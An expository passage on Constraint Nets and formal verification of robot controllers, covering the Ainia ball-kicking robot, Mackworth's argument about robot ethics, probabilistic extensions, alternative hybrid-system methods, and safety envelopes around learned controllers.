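The best-documented constraint-based player is Ainia, a wheeled robot with a camera on a movable mount. Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth (2004), in *Situated Robot Design with Prioritized Constraints*, gave it the task of repeatedly finding, tracking, chasing and kicking a red ball. The requirement consists of four constraints, each with its own solver:

| Priority | Constraint | What the solver does |
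|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball is in the camera image | Searches the floor with the camera and, if necessary, by turning the base |
| 2 | The ball is in the centre of the image | Turns and tilts the camera towards the ball |
| 3 | The base faces the same way as the camera | Turns the base |
| 4 | The robot is at the ball | Drives forward |

All four solvers run at the same time, and units called arbiters decide which commands reach the motors. An arbiter passes on a lower-priority solver's command only if the higher-priority constraints are satisfied. Otherwise it passes on the higher-priority command. Every solver except the last commands the robot not to drive forward, so Ainia advances only when it can see the ball, has it centred and is facing it. Solvers that need different motors can act together, so the camera can keep following the ball while the robot drives.

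The design resembles subsumption, Rodney Brooks's method of building a robot from layers of simple behaviours. Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth objected that designers often stack these layers ad hoc, and that upper layers interfere with lower ones. In Ainia, the order of the constraints determines how the modules fit together. Mackworth later wrote that the list of constraints can be compiled automatically into a controller. But somebody still has to supply a solver for each constraint, so only the arrangement of the solvers is automatic.

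The solvers can disturb each other. The camera sits on the base, so turning the base towards the ball also turns the camera and moves the ball off centre. The second solver then takes over and recentres the ball before the third resumes turning the base. Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth described this alternation but didn't prove that it ends. For a ball at rest, the angle between the base's heading and the ball could serve as a Lyapunov function, because turning the base reduces the angle and recentring the camera leaves it unchanged. A moving ball can increase the angle, and if it moves fast enough, the robot may never catch up.

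### Ainia in simulation and on the floor

Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth first modelled the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings in the Constraint Net software CNJ. In the simulation, Ainia repeatedly found, chased and kicked the ball. They then replaced the modelled body and surroundings with the real ones and left the controller unchanged. The controller ran on a separate computer and sent commands to the robot by radio.

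In the demonstration run, Ainia searched the floor for the ball and chose it over a red book, because the software looks for the red shape closest to a circle. A person then kicked the ball away while Ainia was driving towards it. Ainia stopped, centred the ball again, turned and drove on until it kicked the ball. This is good evidence that the priorities work as intended, since violating the second constraint interrupted work on the fourth, and the robot then worked through the constraints again in the right order.

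The evidence for reliability is weaker. Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth concluded that the robot "always eventually kicks the ball", but they reported no number of trials and no success rate, and no finite number of trials could establish a claim about all future time. They also noted that Ainia might fail if the ball was too fast or too far away, or if another round red object was nearby. The robot could also bump into things and fall over because none of the four constraints concerned safety, so they proposed adding a safety constraint with the highest priority.

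The 2004 paper focuses on building the controller and doesn't include a proof. In 2009 Mackworth wrote that one can prove "in certain circumstances" that the robot kicks the ball repeatedly, but he didn't specify the circumstances. For Spinoza, an earlier robot with a similar task, Mackworth and Zhang had given a general condition for the guarantee, which was that the designer has adequately modelled the dynamics of the robot and the ball. For Ainia, an adequate model would also have to cover what the camera can mistake for a ball.

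## What such proofs show about safe and ethical robots

In his 2007 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Mackworth argued that methods like these have to come before any serious discussion of robot ethics. He separated three questions: what people should do when they design, build and deploy robots, how robots should decide what to do as they become more autonomous, and what ethical issues arise when people and robots interact.

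Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics are a famous attempt at an answer. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. In Asimov's stories, manufacturers build these laws into every robot. Mackworth called the laws and much of the later debate naive because they presuppose technical abilities nobody has yet. Imposing a law on a robot requires modelling the robot, predicting the consequences of its actions, stating the law as a requirement and, most importantly, finding out whether the robot will satisfy it.

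Mackworth proposed filling this gap with Constraint Nets, ∀-automata and the proof rules. The chapter *Architectures and Ethics for Robots* (2011), in the collection *Machine Ethics*, presents constraint satisfaction as a way to put "a firmer technical foundation" under codes of robot ethics. Mackworth's answer to whether robots can do the right thing was "almost always, and we can prove it, sometimes". Real robots will never come with 100 percent guarantees, he wrote, and we need "within-epsilon guarantees", which fall short of certainty by some small amount.

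Mackworth's claim that any well-founded ethical discussion presupposes such methods goes too far. People can sensibly discuss whether to build robot soldiers without a way to prove what one would do. The lack of a method can even be a reason for an ethical decision, such as keeping a robot away from children because nobody can predict what it will do near them. The claim is much stronger when it concerns rules for the robots themselves. A law that delivery robots must give way to pedestrians does little good if neither the manufacturer nor an inspector can tell whether a given robot will obey it.

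In a talk, the roboticist Winfield (2025) used the philosopher James Moor's categories of moral agent. An "explicit" ethical agent can reason about ethics, while the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal is an "implicit" one. Winfield noted that researchers have so far demonstrated very few explicit agents, partly because they are so hard to build. A verified Constraint Net robot is an implicit agent. Its designer does the ethical reasoning, and the proof shows that the design carries out the result. This is enough for Mackworth's argument, since he wanted people to be able to reason about robots whether or not the robots themselves can reason.

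### The model and the world

A proof covers only the model. A U-shaped pocket can trap the maze robot and a slow furnace can make the thermostat fail, although the theorems about both are correct. Mackworth called it "a classic mistake" when early AI researchers confused a robot's model of the world with the world itself, and treating a proof about a Constraint Net as a proof about a robot repeats that mistake.

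Testing has the same weakness, since a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. A proof covers every case in the model, and engineers can check its assumptions against the real robot. If a robot fails despite a correct proof, at least one assumption was false.

Zhang also defined robustness in a way that helps when the designer doesn't know some quantity exactly. Design B is at least as robust as design A if B meets the requirement at every parameter setting where A does. In the thermostat example, the furnace warmed the room by 0.5 degrees a minute and the tolerance was 1 degree. A thermostat that switches 0.5 degrees either side of the target keeps the room in the band if the furnace's lag is under 1 minute. One that switches at 0.2 degrees does so for any lag under 1.6 minutes. The owner can therefore pick the 0.2-degree thermostat as the more robust without measuring the lag,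 though it will switch more often. But the comparison covers only quantities that the designer included in the model, so an open window that was left out could still take the room out of the band.

Zhang listed partial differential equations among the things Constraint Nets cannot model. These equations describe quantities that vary over space as well as time, such as the temperature in a room that is warmer near the radiator. An engineer can divide the room into zones with one temperature each, but the proof then applies only to that simplified model. A net's components and connections are also fixed, so to model people who come and go, the designer has to include components for them in advance and use events to switch those components on and off.

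### Choosing the requirement

A robot can meet its requirement and still not do what its owner wants. Zhang designed a controller that steers the soccer car towards a target position and heading by reducing a combined measure of error. The proof shows that this error never rises if the target is at rest. But if the car already has the right heading and the target is directly to one side, the controller sets the speed to zero, and the car stays beside the target without reaching it. The proof still holds, but someone told only that the controller was "stable" would expect the car to reach the target. Zhang identified these positions and suggested a higher-level controller that would send the car to an intermediate position first.

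Requirements can also contain value judgements. For a simple position controller, Zhang used the error measure e² + λė², where e is the distance from the target position and ė is the rate at which it changes. λ sets how much smooth movement matters compared with accuracy. In the simplest case, the strength of the controller's response to a position error is 1/λ, so reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 makes the response to the same error 100 times as strong. Zhang warned that a very small λ can cause strong oscillation, and that each application needs a compromise. In a factory, the compromise may be about wear on the machine. For a robot arm feeding a patient, it is about the patient's comfort and safety, and mathematics can't determine who should choose λ.

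The proof rules work for bad requirements as well as good ones. Someone could use them to prove that a robot weapon eventually reaches its target. The method can make an ethical argument more precise. Once a designer has written down a value for λ, or a minimum distance from pedestrians, other people can object to that number.

Asimov's laws would need a great deal of this work. Their ordering would be easy to specify, because they are ranked by priority like the soccer robot Ainia's four constraints. But a net would also need a variable for harm, and somebody would have to decide whether harm includes embarrassment or the loss of a job. The clause about inaction is harder still, because whether a robot allowed harm through inaction depends on what would have happened if it had acted. Checking this means comparing the actual trace with other possible traces, which ∀-automata can't do because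 they accept or reject each trace separately. The designer could instead require that no human ever comes to harm, but no robot could achieve that.

"Do the least harm possible" and "use as little energy as possible" fail for the same reason. For energy, a limit is a reasonable substitute. An integrator can add up the energy used so far, and "the total never exceeds 500 joules" is an ordinary safety requirement. A limit on harm is a poorer substitute, because a robot that stays just below the limit satisfies it as fully as one that does no harm at all.

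Timed ∀-automata can specify maximum times but not minimum ones, so they cannot directly express the requirement that a pedestrian light stay green for at least ten seconds. Zhang proposed adding lower bounds as future work.

### Adding probability

In Zhang's original nets, a proof has to hold for every value of the hidden inputs, which is often too strict. If the maze robot's motor may fail at any step, it could fail at every step, and the robot would never get past the obstacle. That possibility, however unlikely, makes it impossible to prove that the robot will get past.

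St-Aubin and Mackworth (2004), in *Probabilistic Constraint Nets*, added operations that work like random number generators. A Gaussian one, for example, takes a mean and a variance and outputs random values with that distribution. Designers can use these operations to model three kinds of uncertainty: inaccuracies in the model of the robot, outside disturbances such as wind, and sensor noise. St-Aubin and Mackworth conceded that no model captures uncertainty exactly, but argued that leaving it out can be worse, because a controller that is ideal in one wind may be dangerous in another.

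They illustrate the effect of noise with the equation x′ = −x(x − 1)(x − 2). Without noise, x settles at 0 if it starts below 1 and at 2 if it starts above 1. In a simulation with noise, x first settled near 0, but around time 12 a large disturbance pushed it past 1 and it moved to 2. Around time 35 it moved back near 0. Noise therefore makes the statement "eventually x is near 0 and stays there" false, though it holds for the same equation without noise when x starts below 1.

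When the model includes probability, a requirement holds at level α if the system satisfies it with probability at least α. For requirements without deadlines, St-Aubin and Mackworth gave rules for proving satisfaction at level 1. The main change is to the decrease rule. Zhang's thesis requires every step from a bad state to lower the rank, while the new rule requires only that each bad state have at least one possible next step that does so. In a system with finitely many states, there is then always some chance of escaping the bad states, and the chance of remaining in them shrinks towards zero over time.

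If each of the maze robot's motor commands fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the original proof no longer works, because a failed command leaves the rank unchanged. But under the new rule, the robot still gets past each obstacle with probability 1.

For deadlines, the new method verifies only the average time, which can be misleading. With obstacles up to 10 squares long, the maze robot's deadline was 20 steps. In the slowest case described earlier, the robot needs 17 successful moves and one step of waiting. If one command in ten fails, the average is 1 + 17/0.9, or about 19.9 steps, which is within the limit, but the robot still misses the deadline about 29 percent of the time.

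St-Aubin and Mackworth applied their method to a three-floor elevator with varying friction and randomly arriving passengers. The elevator had to take a passenger from the first floor to the third within 40 time units on average. They reduced its behaviour to a finite set of states, with a probability of 0.15 that a new request would come up at a floor, and calculated an average of 29.6 units. They also showed that the chance of a trip taking more than 90 units is at most 12 percent. This upper bound is the average squared time divided by the square of the limit, so it is much weaker for shorter limits. For a limit of 40 units, they could conclude only that the chance of a longer trip is at most about 61 percent.

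The calculation assumes that at most one new passenger arrives at a floor and that the chance of an arrival is always the same. Both assumptions would be false in an office building at nine in the morning.

Mackworth's "within-epsilon" guarantee can naturally be read as satisfaction at level 1 − ε. The 2004 framework defines such levels, but St-Aubin and Mackworth were still working on a way to verify levels below 1. Their automatic method also required a finite number of possible values. For continuous and hybrid systems, they had proof rules but no algorithm. Even with a complete method, somebody would have to choose ε. If a million cars each make two trips a day and the chance of a serious failure is one in a million per trip, there will be about two serious failures a day.

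### Other ways to verify hybrid systems

Mackworth's slogan, "No hybrid models for hybrid systems", meant that one formalism should describe the whole robot. Zhang took much of the structure of Constraint Nets from operator nets, the dataflow model behind programming languages such as LUSTRE, and extended it from discrete steps to continuous time.

Hybrid automata, the main alternative, have an advantage in automatic proof. When every variable changes at a constant rate in each state, as in the thermostat, some procedures can verify safety requirements, although they may run for ever on some systems. Zhang acknowledged that no algorithm can always determine which states a hybrid automaton can reach, even for very restricted classes. She wrote that the method based on her own rules for hybrid systems "has no practical use yet" and that the aim was to understand what verifying such systems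 involves.

André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic in the 2000s. It expresses the system and the requirement in one formula, whereas Zhang and Mackworth used a separate language for each. The formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of the program α, which may contain differential equations. Because a run may stop at any moment, such formulas suit safety requirements well. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof.

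HydLa, from Kazunori Ueda's group at Waseda University, is closer in spirit to Constraint Nets. The modeller writes constraints and ranks them, so that "the ball bounces" overrides "the ball falls freely" when the ball reaches the floor. HydLa constraints have no built-in direction, whereas every equation in a Constraint Net computes one variable from others.

Constraint Nets don't seem to have spread far in their first fifteen years. In *Constraint-Based Design of Embedded Intelligent Systems*, Mackworth (1996) called designing such systems a major unsolved challenge for constraint researchers and offered Constraint Nets as a way to approach it. In the 2007 address he still said that adequate methods for modelling robots and predicting their actions didn't exist. The soccer robots, the hydraulic arm and the probabilistic elevator all came from the University of British Columbia.

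### Cameras and learned controllers

Many robots now use neural networks that learn from data to interpret camera images or choose actions. Zhang noted that Constraint Nets can represent neural networks, so a learned controller can be a module like any other, but proving anything about it is difficult. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with more than 24,000 digits, which is too many for any algorithm to list. The designer also needs an equation for how a ball, a carpet and the evening light produce an image, and nobody can write one that covers every living room.

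The camera's mistakes tend to repeat, so a proof that models them as independent random noise in a Probabilistic Constraint Net could be far too optimistic. If a detector misses the ball in 1 percent of images and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in 10²⁰. But if the detector misses the ball because of the light, it may miss it in every image until the light changes.

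A more promising approach leaves the learned controller out of the safety proof. The designer treats the controller's commands as hidden inputs, which may take any value, and adds a simple safety constraint that overrides them. For a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the robot travels at most another 0.1 metres. A distance sensor that triggers the brakes at 0.4 metres therefore keeps the robot from hitting anything that stands still, whatever the neural network commands. The proof depends on the sensor and the brakes, which engineers can test separately. It doesn't cover a person who walks into the robot, and it can't show that the robot will ever reach the ball.
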